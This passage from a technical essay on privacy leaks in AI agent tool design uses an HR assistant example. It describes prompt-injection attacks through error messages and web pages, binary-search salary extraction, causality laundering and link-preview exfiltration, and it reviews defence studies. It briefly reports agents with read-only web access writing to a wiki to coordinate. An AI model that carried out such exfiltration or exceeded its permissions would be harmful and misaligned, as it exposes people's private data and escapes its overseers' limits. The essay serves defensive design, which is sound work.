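In their tests, typed questions only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. Three recent models did about as well with the system as without it on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a real site for software projects, agents failed at tasks that needed text, such as "What new feature is this issue requesting?" Their completion rate fully recovered once the system could return text the user had approved.

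None of these results measures how well typed returns protect secrets. In the calendar test, Jacob and colleagues counted a leak only if a marker phrase from the user's calendar appeared in the agent's emails. The typed agent never sent that phrase, but it still had to propose times, and each proposal reveals a time when the user is free. Someone who kept declining and asking for alternatives could work out much of the user's schedule for the week.

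### Ten questions to find a salary

Suppose the company removes the salary from `get_staff_record`. Managers still need to check who qualifies for certain benefits, so a new tool tells them whether an employee earns at least a given amount. Each answer is a yes or no and carries at most 1 bit. The company's pay scale has 1,024 steps, from 40,000 to 167,875 at intervals of 125. A hijacked assistant can find Lindt's salary by halving the range each time:

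| Question | Does Lindt earn at least | Answer | Salaries still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104,000? | No | 512 |
| 2 | 72,000? | Yes | 256 |
| 3 | 88,000? | No | 128 |
| 4 | 80,000? | Yes | 64 |
| 5 | 84,000? | Yes | 32 |
| 6 | 86,000? | No | 16 |
| 7 | 85,000? | No | 8 |
| 8 | 84,500? | No | 4 |
| 9 | 84,250? | No | 2 |
| 10 | 84,125? | No | 1 |

After ten questions only 84,000 is left. Ten is also the smallest number that always works, because log₂ 1,024 = 10. In general,

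total leakage ≤ bits per answer × number of answers.

Narrower answers slow this attack but don't stop it. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports the same pattern in attacks on language models themselves, such as extracting a hidden system prompt. The number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information in each answer, and measurements on seven models closely matched this relationship. If a designer halves the information in each answer, the attacker needs about twice as many queries.

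The salary tool is weak because the caller chooses the threshold. If the benefit has a single limit of 60,000, the designer can build that limit into the tool. The tool then gives the same answer about Lindt however often the assistant asks, so it reveals only 1 bit until her salary changes. A tool that returns one of four fixed salary bands reveals at most 2 bits in total. Nikolić and colleagues let the agent write its own questions and choose the type of each answer, which suits public web pages. On a staff database, that freedom would let the agent ask the ten questions above.

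### Information in the shape of a result

A result can also carry information in its length, its order and the fields it includes. If a tool lists which of a team's eight members are away today, any combination is possible, so the list carries up to 8 bits. The number of people away carries up to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, and whether anyone is away carries up to 1 bit. A manager planning cover may need only the number of people away.

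The order of results can reveal even more. Suppose a tool lists all eight members of the team, whose names everybody already knows. If the database returns them in order of salary, the order carries up to log₂ 8! ≈ 15.3 bits. That is more information than one exact salary on the company's scale would carry, even though the list contains no salaries. Sorting by name would prevent this with almost no extra work.

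Optional fields leak information by being present or absent. If a record includes `leave_ends` only for people on leave, the model can infer that Lindt is on leave without reading the date. Replacing the date with an opaque reference helps only if every record has one. Result counts can also leak information. A search for employees called Lindt who earn at least 84,000 returns either one result or none, which reveals whether she earns that much even if the result is an opaque reference.

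A schema that allows lists can carry much more information than its individual types suggest. In the bug-fixing agent, a single region of code carries about 30 bits if the project has 1,000 files of 500 lines each, so a list of ten regions could carry about 300 bits.

### Leak budgets

A leak budget limits the total number of bits, or of answers, that an interface may give in a session. If all 1,024 salaries are equally likely, the effect of a budget is easy to work out. With *b* bits, the attacker can receive at most 2^*b* different series of answers, and can name one salary for each. So at most 2^*b* of the 1,024 possible salaries lead to a correct guess:

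chance of guessing the salary ≤ 2^*b* / 1,024.

Five bits give an attacker a 1 in 32 chance, and each further bit doubles that chance. If an attacker can start a new session, the designer should count answers per employee as well as per session.

*Trident* (2026) describes an agent with budgets of this kind. Its planner never reads untrusted text but gets typed answers about it from another model. Each answer uses as many bits of the budget as it could carry. Picking one of *n* candidates, for example, uses log₂(*n* + 1) bits, because the answer may be "none". Opaque references use no bits, but Trident either counts list lengths, optional fields and ordering against the budget or hides them. Finding out whether a call succeeded uses 1 bit of a separate budget if the outcome might depend on hidden data.

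Before showing the planner a typed answer, Trident deducts an amount from the relevant budget that is the same whatever the answer is. The planner can see how much of each budget remains, so if the amount depended on the answer, the balance would reveal it. If the budget runs short partway through a query with several answers, Trident withholds the rest. Before a query starts, Trident also reserves the amount needed to report success or failure. If too little remains for that, it doesn't run the query and gives the planner a fixed notice.

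With budgets of β and σ bits, an attacker who controls the untrusted text can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action for the agent, if everything else stays the same. A computer has checked the proof. None of the ten earlier systems in the paper's comparison keeps such a budget. FIDES, for example, labels a single answer as 1 bit but does not add up the bits across answers.

Trident's budgets limit how far untrusted text can influence the agent, not how much secret data gets out. The paper leaves secrets to future work and suggests a separate budget for each recipient. Bits would be counted the same way, but the budgets might have to be very different in size. On a benchmark of 45 tasks that depend on untrusted text, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of typed answers, depending on the model. If ordinary work with staff records needed as many, a budget large enough for that work would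 also let out two exact salaries at 10 bits each. A designer would probably need a much smaller budget for questions about pay than for the whole session.

Tight budgets also stop some legitimate work. The researchers replayed their recorded runs with both budgets capped at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and with three other models it fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. Looser caps, set so that 95% of successful runs without an attack would stay within each budget, lowered it by 1 to 5 points. These are estimates, because a planner shown its remaining budget might have sent fewer questions. The budgets never ran out in the original runs, so the low rate of successful attacks there came from hiding the text, checking each call against a policy and asking the user.

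*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget for disclosing the secrets themselves, though in written answers rather than tool results. A small model on the user's computer reads a private document and writes the answer together with a stronger cloud model, which sees only what the user has approved, such as the question. Each word or part of a word uses up some of the budget, depending on how much the document changed its probability, and a ledger on the user's computer tracks the total. Once the budget runs out, the document no longer affects the answer.

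They tested this on school mathematics problems, hiding all the numbers from the cloud model. The smaller of two local models solved 41% of the problems alone and 83% with the cloud model's help and no limit on leakage. Budgets of up to about 23 bits per answer gave little or no improvement over the cloud model working without the numbers. A budget of about 92 bits recovered two-thirds of the gain. A worked solution has to use the numbers in the problem, so a small budget excludes most of what makes the answer useful.

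Yuan and colleagues also show that budgets add up, so *n* answers about the same document can leak *n* times the budget for one. They measure leakage as an average, which gives a weaker guarantee than limiting the number of possible replies. With a budget of about 5.8 bits, their bound still allows a 34% chance of guessing a random six-digit code. If the tool could give only about 55 different replies, which is what 5.8 bits allow, the chance would be at most about 55 in a million.

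## Error messages and refusals

A tool that returns very little can still reveal a secret when it refuses a call. Suppose the company moves leave details out of `get_staff_record` into separate leave files, which only HR may open. An employee has a leave file only while on leave. A new tool, `get_leave_file`, takes a name and returns the file if the caller has permission. The managers' assistant doesn't have permission, so it should learn nothing about anyone's leave. But the tool returns "permission denied" when the assistant requests Mara Lindt's file, and "not found" when it requests the file of a colleague who is at work. The assistant can infer from the different errors that Lindt is on leave.

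*CWE-204*, a 2006 entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers observable response discrepancies, where differences in a system's responses reveal information to an attacker. It lists many cases. One version control system gave different errors for files that existed and files that didn't, so an attacker could test for any file on the machine. One operating system showed a different message for a correct password even when direct remote login was switched off, so attackers could keep guessing until they found the password.

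### Counting the replies

As with return values, the number of possible replies limits how much a caller can learn. The table compares three ways for `get_leave_file` to refuse the assistant's request.

| Possible replies | Number | Most the assistant can learn from one call |
|---|---|---|
| "Denied: holiday file", "Denied: sick-leave file", "Denied: parental-leave file" or "not found" | 4 | 2 bits |
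| "Permission denied" or "not found" | 2 | 1 bit |
| The same reply in every case | 1 | 0 bits |

The first design reveals Lindt's exact status in one call, while the second reveals only whether she is on leave. But if the tool took the type of leave as a second argument, the assistant could ask for her holiday, sick-leave and parental-leave files in turn, and the vaguer wording would reveal just as much as the first design.

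The leak again grows with the number of calls. In a company of 200 people, one call per name produces a list of everyone on leave. That is up to 200 bits, or about 122 on average if 15% of staff are away and their absences are independent.

If the assistant is allowed to open some files but not others, each call has three possible outcomes (success, "permission denied" and "not found") and reveals up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A series of calls can therefore show which files exist and which of those the company protects. This information can be sensitive even if nobody ever opens a protected file. For example, an attacker could have the assistant try folder names such as `site_closure` and `redundancies`, and a single "permission denied" would suggest that the company may be planning a closure or job cuts. Random identifiers make such guessing much harder, but they don't help when the tool accepts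 employees' names.

### From a refusal to an email

An outside attacker doesn't see the agent's errors, so the agent has to relay what it learned from them. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack in which a prompt injection tells the agent to read `/etc/shadow`, where Linux stores hashed passwords. A policy check refuses the call, and the agent then sends an email saying "shadow file exists on this host". The email is short, looks harmless and copies nothing from any tool's result, so a tracker that follows copied data would let it through.

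In the company's case, the attacker could use their page on employment law to tell the assistant to request Lindt's leave file and signal the reply through the greeting of a later email.

Chinaei defines causality laundering by four conditions:

1. The system denies a call.
2. A later call has an effect that someone can observe.
3. No returned data connects the two calls.
4. The later call would have been different if the agent had not made the first call or had not seen the denial.

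The fourth condition is the hard one to check, because it depends on what happens inside the model.

Chinaei distinguishes three variants. In denial inference exfiltration, the agent learns one fact from one refusal and sends it out immediately, as in the example above. In multi-probe fingerprinting, it tries many files or addresses and then sends out the whole pattern of successes and refusals. In laundered composition, it makes a permitted call between the refusal and the message, for instance by using a calculator to turn the refusal into a number that it then includes in the message.

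Chinaei argues that label-based systems such as FIDES miss these leaks because a refused call returns no data to carry a label. However, an error is also text that the model reads, so a system could easily give it the same confidentiality label as the data it depends on. Anything the assistant wrote after a refusal from `get_leave_file` would then count as confidential, and FIDES's permitted-flow policy would stop the assistant from emailing it to the attacker. The label would also block harmless emails, and the assistant could still leak information by choosing whether to send some public text.

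### Three established rules

Web developers have long had to hide which pages and accounts exist. A web server normally answers a request for a forbidden page with the code 403 and a request for a missing page with 404. The 2022 HTTP standard lets a server answer 404 in both cases to hide that a forbidden page exists. Guidewire's *Authentication failure error messages* describes an insurance API that does so, returning the same code and the same kind of message whether a record is off limits to the caller or doesn't exist.

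Google's *Authorization checks* says a service must answer every failed permission check with the code PERMISSION_DENIED and a message of the form "Permission {p} denied on resource {r} (or it might not exist)." A caller without permission therefore can't tell whether the resource exists. Google rejects the alternative, returning 404 ("not found") in both cases, because it makes problems harder to diagnose. A developer who gets "not found" may spend a long time looking for a record that is there, and only gets "permission denied" after acquiring some of the permissions. Google Cloud's storage service uses nearly the same wording.

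For an agent, Google's wording is probably better. Both approaches hide the same fact, but "not found" is sometimes false, and a model may well take it literally. An assistant that gets "not found" for a restricted staff record might tell a manager that Lindt doesn't work there, or try to create a second record for her.

The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends that a login page give the same reply, such as "Login failed; Invalid user ID or password", whether the password is wrong, the account doesn't exist or an administrator has disabled it. OWASP warns that a site can still reveal the difference by sending different status codes with identical text, or by taking longer to answer when the account exists. The status code matters for tools too, because an agent's program may pass it to the model along with the message.

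OWASP also notes that generic replies confuse legitimate users, some of whom will give up. It suggests choosing between generic and specific messages based on how critical the application and its data are. For sites that need specific errors, it recommends a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated guessing. A tool built for an agent can't use a CAPTCHA, but it can limit the number of attempts.

### Designing a uniform error

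A uniform error is the same reply for all failures that would reveal stored data if their replies differed. A designer could build one for `get_leave_file` in five steps.

1. **Check permission before existence.** The tool decides from the caller's identity and the request whether this caller may open this employee's leave file. It does not look for the file first.
2. **Give every refused caller the same reply.** A suitable text is "You do not have permission to open this leave file, or it does not exist." The status code and the set of fields must also be identical.
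3. **Validate the request.** If a caller with permission sends a malformed date, the tool explains exactly what is wrong with it.
4. **Merge the remaining failures that depend on hidden data.** A caller may have permission to use the tool but not to know, for example, that HR has sealed a file during a dispute. Missing and sealed files should then produce the same reply.
5. **Log the real cause.** The log has to be somewhere that the agent can't read. MITRE gives similar advice and warns developers to consider what an attacker could learn from the log.

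The order of the first three steps follows Google's rule that services must check authorisation before they validate anything. This matters because validation code tends to acquire checks that query the database, such as "this leave overlaps with existing leave", and a caller without permission should never trigger them. Validating only a date's format first would be harmless.

If a service can't check permission on a record because the record doesn't exist, Google has it check whether the caller may read the contents of the collection that would hold the record. The service may return a plain "not found" only if the caller passes that check. An HR assistant that can already list every leave file, for example, learns nothing new from being told that one doesn't exist.

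To separate the failures that a tool can explain from those it has to merge, let *e*(*r*, *d*) be the tool's reply to request *r* when the datastore is *d*. A failure is request-dependent if

*e*(*r*, *d*₁) = *e*(*r*, *d*₂) for all *d*₁ and *d*₂,

so that the caller would get the same error whatever the company had stored. Such an error can be as detailed as the designer likes. A failure is data-dependent if the reply to the same request can change with the datastore. The tool then has to give the same reply for any two datastores that differ only in data the caller may not see. This is non-interference, applied to a single reply instead of the agent's whole run.

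| Failure | Depends on | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The date is 31 February | The request | Full explanation |
| The request asks for a field called `salery` | The request and the published schema | Full explanation, with a list of valid fields |
| No employee has this name | Stored data | Uniform error |
| The employee exists, but the caller may not see the file | Stored data | Uniform error |
| The employee has no leave file | Stored data | Uniform error |
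| The requested leave overlaps with existing leave | Stored data | Uniform error, unless the caller may see the existing leave |

Google's general guidance on errors is to write brief messages that help the reader fix the problem. The full explanations in the first two rows can follow this guidance without loss of privacy.

Some error messages seem to depend only on the request but also depend on stored records. If a manager's assistant misspells a name and the tool replies "Did you mean Mara Lindt?", the suggestion confirms that the company employs someone by that name. A list of valid options is safe if it comes from the published schema, but it leaks information if the tool builds it from current records. If `leave_ends` is a valid field only for people on leave, an invalid-field error reveals that the person is not on leave. Designers can test for these leaks by sending the same request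 to two test databases that differ only in the secret and comparing the complete replies.

### Success is still an answer

Returning the same error for every failure hides why a call failed, but not whether it failed. If a call's success depends on a secret, each call can still leak up to 1 bit about that secret.

Suppose a tool called `check_bonus` tests whether a proposed bonus is within the company's limit of a tenth of salary. A detailed error, such as "This exceeds the employee's limit of 8,400", reveals Lindt's salary in one call. If the error says only "Bonus not accepted", the assistant learns at most 1 bit per call, but it can still find her salary in ten calls by varying the amount, as with the tool that compares salaries with a threshold.

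Access rules can leak in the same way if they depend on the secret. Say the company lets the assistant open holiday and sick-leave files but not parental-leave files. The assistant looks up Lindt's leave and gets the uniform error, which by itself could mean that she is at work. But if another tool reports that she isn't at work today, parental leave is the only explanation left, even though each tool followed its own rules. The company could prevent this by blocking the assistant from all leave files, so that the error would be the same whatever kind of leave she was on.

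Trying to create a record can also reveal whether it already exists. Google describes a user who can't read a collection but can add to it, choosing the name of each new item. If the name is taken, the attempt fails, and the user learns that the item exists. Google doesn't ask services to hide this. It tells them to check only the permissions for the operation the user called, because more elaborate logic is hard to get right and can cause leaks of its own. A designer can avoid the problem by having the system choose the names.

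A tool can sometimes hide success as well. OWASP recommends that a password-recovery page always show the same message, saying that an email will be sent if the address is in the database. Only the owner of the inbox then finds out whether the account exists. The bonus tool could similarly accept every well-formed proposal and have payroll send its decision to the manager. This works only if the assistant doesn't need the answer and can't read the manager's inbox. Otherwise, the company can limit the number of bonus checks per employee, as with any leak budget.

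### Raw exception text

Many tools call third-party software and pass its exceptions straight to the model. These exceptions are free text, usually written to help a programmer find the fault, so there is no fixed limit on how much they can reveal. Suppose the assistant tries to book Lindt on a training course through an outside supplier's HR software, and the software returns "Booking overlaps with parental_leave record 4471 for Mara Lindt". That message reveals her leave status even if the company designed its own tool to return only "booked" or "not booked".

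Error messages are also a route for prompt injection. *VATS* (2026) tested an attacker who controlled one codebase search tool. When the agent called the tool, the tool returned a false error containing instructions to email private files to the attacker. The researchers varied the supposed cause of the error (such as an expired login or a compliance block), the tone, and the position of the instructions. Models followed instructions in errors more readily than the same instructions in a successful result. The agent's prompt gave no guidance on handling errors, so a well-configured agent might resist more often. The researchers also counted attempts in which the model only proposed the email in text.

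Models may follow instructions in error messages more readily because genuine errors contain instructions too. Of 3,001 error messages in 150 widely used MCP servers, 949 include instructions on what to do next, according to *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026). An attacker's message, such as "log in again by sending your files to this address", has the same form as these genuine instructions.

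The fix for both problems is to catch the exception inside the tool and replace it with one of a few fixed codes, each with text the company wrote. With eight codes, the reply carries at most 3 bits of information and can't include an attacker's words. The designer still has to merge any codes whose differences would reveal stored data. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that refusals and technical faults reach the model as the same kind of text. They recommend leaving recovery advice out of refusals, which hardly affected recovery from faults in their tests (82% against 83%).

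### Tracking refusals with ARM

Chinaei proposes a different defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which leaves the refusals as they are and restricts what the agent does next. ARM is a program that sits between the agent and its tools, checks each call against its rules, and keeps a graph of calls, results and denials. When it denies a call, it adds the denial to the graph and automatically links it to the next call with what Chinaei calls a counterfactual edge. If a path with such an edge leads to a proposed call, ARM blocks that call and gives the reason as "causality laundering detected". Ordinary code makes these decisions, and each took less than a millisecond in Chinaei's tests.

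ARM links calls by their order because it can't observe the model's reasoning. It assumes that a denial may have influenced whatever comes next.

Chinaei tested ARM on three scripted attacks. The first was the denied read of `/etc/shadow` followed by the email. In the second, an untrusted email about a 50,000-dollar transfer passed through a formatting tool before the agent forwarded it to the finance department. In the third, a contact record combined a trusted name with an email address supplied by the attacker. ARM blocked all three attacks. Chinaei's simpler baseline, which checks whether the values in a call appeared earlier in the session, blocked none.

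Only the first of these three attacks involves a refusal, and none involves multi-probe fingerprinting or laundered composition. Chinaei designed each attack so that stopping it requires a feature the baseline lacks, and the tests used no language model. They therefore show that the code works as intended on three chosen examples, but they are very weak evidence of how often ARM would stop real attacks. Even if the three had been a random sample, stopping all of them would be consistent with a true rate of stopping attacks as low as 37%, at the 95% confidence level.

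The first test is also a flawed example of a leak. ARM denied the read because `/etc/shadow` is on a list of protected paths, and did so before any tool looked for the file. It would have given the same denial on a machine with no such file. The agent could learn from the denial that a rule protects this path, but not that the file exists.

More generally, ARM records a denial only when its own rules block a call. If it allows a call and the tool returns "permission denied", ARM stores that as an ordinary result. `get_leave_file` works this way, so ARM would probably treat its response about Lindt as data from a trusted tool and let the assistant email the attacker. As described, ARM doesn't record the refusals most likely to reveal stored data as denials, since its own denials mostly reveal its rules. The company could adapt ARM to record tools' refusals as denials too.

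False alarms would then matter more. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to plan cover for next week. The assistant requests a leave file, gets a refusal, and tries to look up the public rules on temporary contracts. ARM would block the lookup because it follows a refusal. Agents are regularly refused and, as *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports, often retry the same call. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM will block some harmless calls but did not measure how many.

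The published algorithm may be stricter still. Read literally, it would block every later call in the session after a single denial, because each blocked call creates a new denial, which ARM links to the next call. But Chinaei writes that ARM can miss leaks that take several steps, which suggests that the prototype lets some of these calls through.

A uniform error is the better defence where the company controls the tool. The error doesn't show whether Lindt has a leave file, so the assistant can't pass that on, however long it waits or however many other tools it uses first. The assistant can also keep working after a refusal. ARM's approach makes more sense for tools whose errors the company can't rewrite, or where success and failure must remain distinct. Even there, ARM would be less disruptive if it linked only refusals that could depend on stored data, and blocked only later calls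 that an outsider could observe. The assistant could then still check a colleague's calendar after a refusal, but not email a stranger.

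## Side effects that reveal private data

Narrow results and uniform errors limit what the assistant learns about Mara Lindt, but not what outsiders learn from its calls. Outsiders can see some calls even when the tool only reads data. If the assistant opens an email that asks for a read receipt, the mail program may tell the sender when someone opened it. A shared document may show its owner who has viewed it, playing a video raises its view count, and the search company keeps a log of queries.

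### What "read-only" leaves out

Developers usually call a tool read-only if it doesn't change the data it works on. The HTTP standard similarly calls a request to fetch a page "safe". But the standard also notes, in a passage quoted by the software consultancy thoughtbot, that most servers add every request to an access log. Likewise, `search_web` is read-only, but a search still adds an entry to a log that the search company can read.

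Tool descriptions rarely capture this difference. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes four optional hints that a developer can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a program can safely repeat a call, and whether it interacts with the outside world. None of them covers who can see a call. `search_web` would be accurately labeled read-only, so a client program might run it without asking the user. It would also be labeled safe to repeat, so the program might retry a failed search several times and leave a new log entry each time.

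The hint about the outside world comes closest. The blog gives an example policy in which a client could use it to block outside tools once a session has accessed private data. However, hints don't enforce anything, and a dishonest server can set them falsely.

### Requests that nobody asked for

Some requests happen without the user or the model initiating them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a web address can carry data to a site, and that sites commonly log the addresses people request. Suppose a hijacked assistant replies to a manager in a chat program with a link to the attacker's site that ends in `?s=84000`, where 84000 is Lindt's salary. If the manager clicks the link, the attacker can read the salary in the server log.

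The secret may leak even if the manager doesn't click the link. Many chat programs show previews of links, and the security firm PromptArmor notes that a preview makes the same type of request as a click. An image in the reply can have the same effect, because the program loads it automatically. A link can also reveal the secret without containing it. If the attacker's site has one page for each kind of leave, a preview of the parental-leave page reveals Lindt's status.

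According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the blog's author reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft responded that May by generally preventing Bing Chat from loading images.

Automatic fetching can also let an attack in. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested an assistant that previews any web address in the conversation and puts the page's title, description and text into the model's context. The user always typed "summarize this page", and the page contained a hidden instruction to send an API key from the context to the attacker's server. The researchers varied three things:

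- **Place:** the page's title, its description, its body text or the text of a link.
- **Delivery:** directly, or through a chain of redirects.
- **Method:** the whole secret in one request, or four fragments in separate requests.

The experiment included 30 runs of each of the 16 combinations. The assistant sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of these 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of those 423, its reply to the user looked harmless. It never contacted the server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

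Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The assistant contacted the server in 99% of runs when told to send the secret in one request, and in 77% when told to send it in fragments. These figures count any request to the server, even one without a secret. The first request contained sensitive data in 97% of the single-request runs but only 26% of the fragment runs.

The success rates are a poor guide to current agents because Lan and colleagues used a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, with a minimal prompt and the secret placed directly in its context. The harmless-looking replies are more likely to occur with current agents too, because a model can easily write a good summary and send a request in the same session. *AgentLeak* (2026) found a similar pattern with five older models. In over 65% of scenarios, private data escaped into tool arguments or logs while the visible answer revealed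 none. A company that checks only the assistant's replies would miss most such leaks.

Lan and colleagues also tested defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100 |
| A warning in the system prompt | 67 |
| Tags and warning together | 57 |
| A list of permitted domains | 0 |

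With the list of domains, the model still tried to contact the attacker every time, but the program blocked the request. No attack succeeded with filters that looked for secrets in outgoing addresses either, but the model attempted the request in only 23% of runs with one filter and in none with another. A filter that checks addresses after the model has written them shouldn't affect what the model attempts, so something else may have differed between the tests.

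The list worked partly because the attacker's domain was obviously not on it. A trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere, and a company would probably have to permit the conference site where Lindt is due to speak. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the domain. ChatGPT automatically fetches an address only if an independent web crawler that has no access to users' conversations has already seen it. An address ending in `?s=84000` would probably fail this test, and ChatGPT would then look for another site or warn the user. OpenAI also uses a related check that either shows the user the data a request would send or blocks the request.

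This rule protects secrets contained in a web address, but not secrets that the agent reveals by choosing among public pages. Claude's web-reading tool has a comparable rule: it opens only the exact addresses that the user typed or a search returned. Willison (2026) reports that a researcher found a flaw in that rule.

### Calls that the agent never needed

An agent usually waits for the result of one tool call before choosing the next. To save time, some agent programs guess which calls the model will make and send them early. If a guess is wrong, the program discards the result of the speculative call, but whoever received the call can keep a record of it. Mohammadi and colleagues refer to these abandoned calls as ghost tool calls.

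Say a manager looks at Lindt's record and then asks about the rules on hiring temporary staff. While the model is still planning, the program sends three calls:

1. a search for "rules on hiring temporary staff"
2. a search for "parental leave pay on a salary of 84,000"
3. a request for a staffing agency's price list

The answer uses only the first search. The issued trace, *S*, contains every call the program sent, which is all three. The committed trace, *C*, contains only the calls whose results or effects the agent used. If *O*ᵢ(*S*) is what observer *i* can see of the issued trace, the extra exposure caused by speculation is

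Δᵢ = *O*ᵢ(*S*) \ *O*ᵢ(*C*),

where the backslash means "in the first but not in the second". For the search company, Δ is the query about Lindt's pay. For the agency, it is the request for prices. *O*ᵢ(*C*) stands for what the observer would have seen if the program had never speculated, so Δ can also include a change in the timing of a call that the agent did use.

If the observer keeps its own records, the program can't shrink Δ after sending the call. A program can often delay or reverse a change, for example by cancelling a booking, but it can't erase a query from the search company's records. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the program has to decide before it sends the call, and their design has five possible decisions.

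| Decision | What the program does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Sends the call unchanged | Search for the rules on temporary staff |
| Rewrite | Replaces sensitive arguments with general ones | Search for "leave pay rules" |
| Substitute locally | Gets an answer from a source inside the company | Look in a stored copy of the guidance |
| Defer | Waits until the agent needs the call, then checks again | Ask for the agency's prices only if the manager wants them |
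| Block | Drops the call | Refuse a search company that isn't on the approved list |

The program tests the conditions in a fixed order. It blocks tools and destinations that the policy doesn't list, then defers speculative calls that the model is unlikely to need. It rewrites highly sensitive arguments, and uses a local substitute if the policy forbids showing the call to an outside provider. It also defers a call that would exceed the task's budget for sensitive requests. A call goes out unchanged only if it passes every test and has no missing labels.

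To measure the leak, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each task a hidden sensitive topic, such as a health or employment problem. Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the adversary. It received only the data visible to the tool providers and had to pick the topic from a list. In the first of three tests, 30 tasks had fixed plans, so the calls the agent needed were always the same. In the second, a live model planned the same 30 tasks. The third used 150 tasks and replayed the same recorded speculative calls under each policy. The table shows how often the adversary picked the right topic.

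| Policy | Fixed plan (%) | Live planner (%) | Replay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation without protection | 97 | 49 | 10.4 |
| Scrubbing the records afterwards | 97 | 50 | 10.4 |
| Speculating only with read-only tools | 97 | 49 | 12.4 |
| Speculating only with permitted tools | 97 | 49 | 10.4 |
| No speculation | 44 | 34 | 8.0 |
| Rewriting | 53 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Local substitution | 42 | 0 | 0.0 |
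| Random guessing | 3 | 3 | 0.7 |

Scrubbing, read-only limits and allow-lists made almost no difference because the provider still received the same revealing queries. Rewriting and local substitution helped a great deal.

It is less clear how much harm speculation itself does. It raised the leak rate by 52 percentage points with a fixed plan, about 14 with a live planner and 2.4 in the replay, where the difference was borderline statistically significant. The fixed-plan test shows clearly how speculation leaks data but probably exaggerates how much it matters. In the other two tests, an agent that never speculated gave away the topic 70% to 77% as often as one that did. Most of the leak in those tests therefore came from calls the agent had decided to make, and would remain if a designer only turned off speculation.

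The zeros for local substitution largely follow from the set-up. In a separate run on the 150 tasks, no calls under this policy reached an outside provider, so the adversary had nothing to examine. In the fixed-plan test, about one call per task still reached an outside provider, and the adversary did roughly as well as it did without speculation.

Most of the information was in the tool calls' arguments. Hiding the tools' names or replacing their addresses with neutral ones changed nothing. Filtering personal details out of free text before sending it didn't help, presumably because a query such as "tenant rights lease termination penalty" contains no personal details and still reveals what the user is worried about. The researchers also built a policy modelled on FIDES, with labels on each field. The adversary was right 13.1% of the time against it, which is statistically indistinguishable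 from its accuracy with no protection.

None of the policies had a measurable effect on task success. On 30 tasks, a model judge scored the twelve policies between 77% and 83%, and the margins of error all overlapped. Rewriting and local substitution both scored 79%, compared with 83% for no speculation. But the tools were simulated, so this is weak evidence of how well a stored copy would replace a live web search.

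Speculation also saved little time. It cut the typical running time by 5.4% with one search tool and by 12.3% when each task used at least three tools in parallel. A company that handles staff records could probably accept the slower running times without it.

The guarantee depends on correct labels, and the prototype's labels were poor. It labelled every argument "intent-revealing", and its labels matched a stronger model's only 31% of the time. Rewriting may therefore have done well partly because the prototype treated every query as sensitive. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled about 20% of sensitive items as public, the adversary's success rate in the replay rose to 5.8% with rewriting and 7.8% with local substitution, compared with 11.6% with no protection.

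### Holding back file changes and requests

A program can predict the effects of a narrow tool, such as `send_email`, from the call, but it can't do this for a shell, which runs any text command on a computer. One shell command can start other programs that read hundreds of files and contact several servers. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) describes a shell that extends FIDES-style labels to this case by monitoring what each command does.

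FLOWSH runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connections to the outside are files and a network proxy that FLOWSH monitors. The command starts with the label of the agent's context and picks up the label of every file it opens and every server it contacts:

ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted).

FLOWSH also joins the labels of any variables the agent passes to the command. It saves labels with the files that a command writes, so the labels persist into later sessions.

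FLOWSH stages changes to files in a separate layer, where the command can use them but other programs can't. When the command finishes, FLOWSH checks the changes against the policy and applies them if they pass. Otherwise, it asks the user to accept or reject all of them, because accepting only some could leave the files inconsistent.

Staging doesn't work for network requests, because nobody can take back a request that a server has received, so the proxy checks each one before forwarding it. If it blocks a request, the command continues without a reply, and the agent can later ask the user for permission to try again. Even a request that only reads a page counts as an effect. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with permission only to read the web wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents.

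An evaluation compared FLOWSH with a setting that asks the user before every shell command. It used 17 office tasks and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent ran on GPT-6.2 Sol and did each task three times.

| Setting | Office tasks completed (%) | Approvals per completed office task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed (%) | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task |
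|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every command | 96.1 | 6.7 | 77.5 | 9.7 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2 | 1.2 | 67.8 | 0.4 |
| FLOWSH with nobody to approve | 58.8 | 0 | 61.8 | 0 |

FLOWSH cut approvals 5.8-fold on the office tasks and 22.5-fold on Terminal-Bench, but its task completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. On Terminal-Bench, 21 of its 86 failed runs needed a program to keep running in the background, which FLOWSH doesn't allow. Each shell command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second without monitoring, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

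The first two rows assume an ideal approver who rejects every call influenced by an attack and accepts all others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests in its coding agent and pay less attention as the number of requests grows. The reduction in approvals is therefore more valuable than the table suggests.

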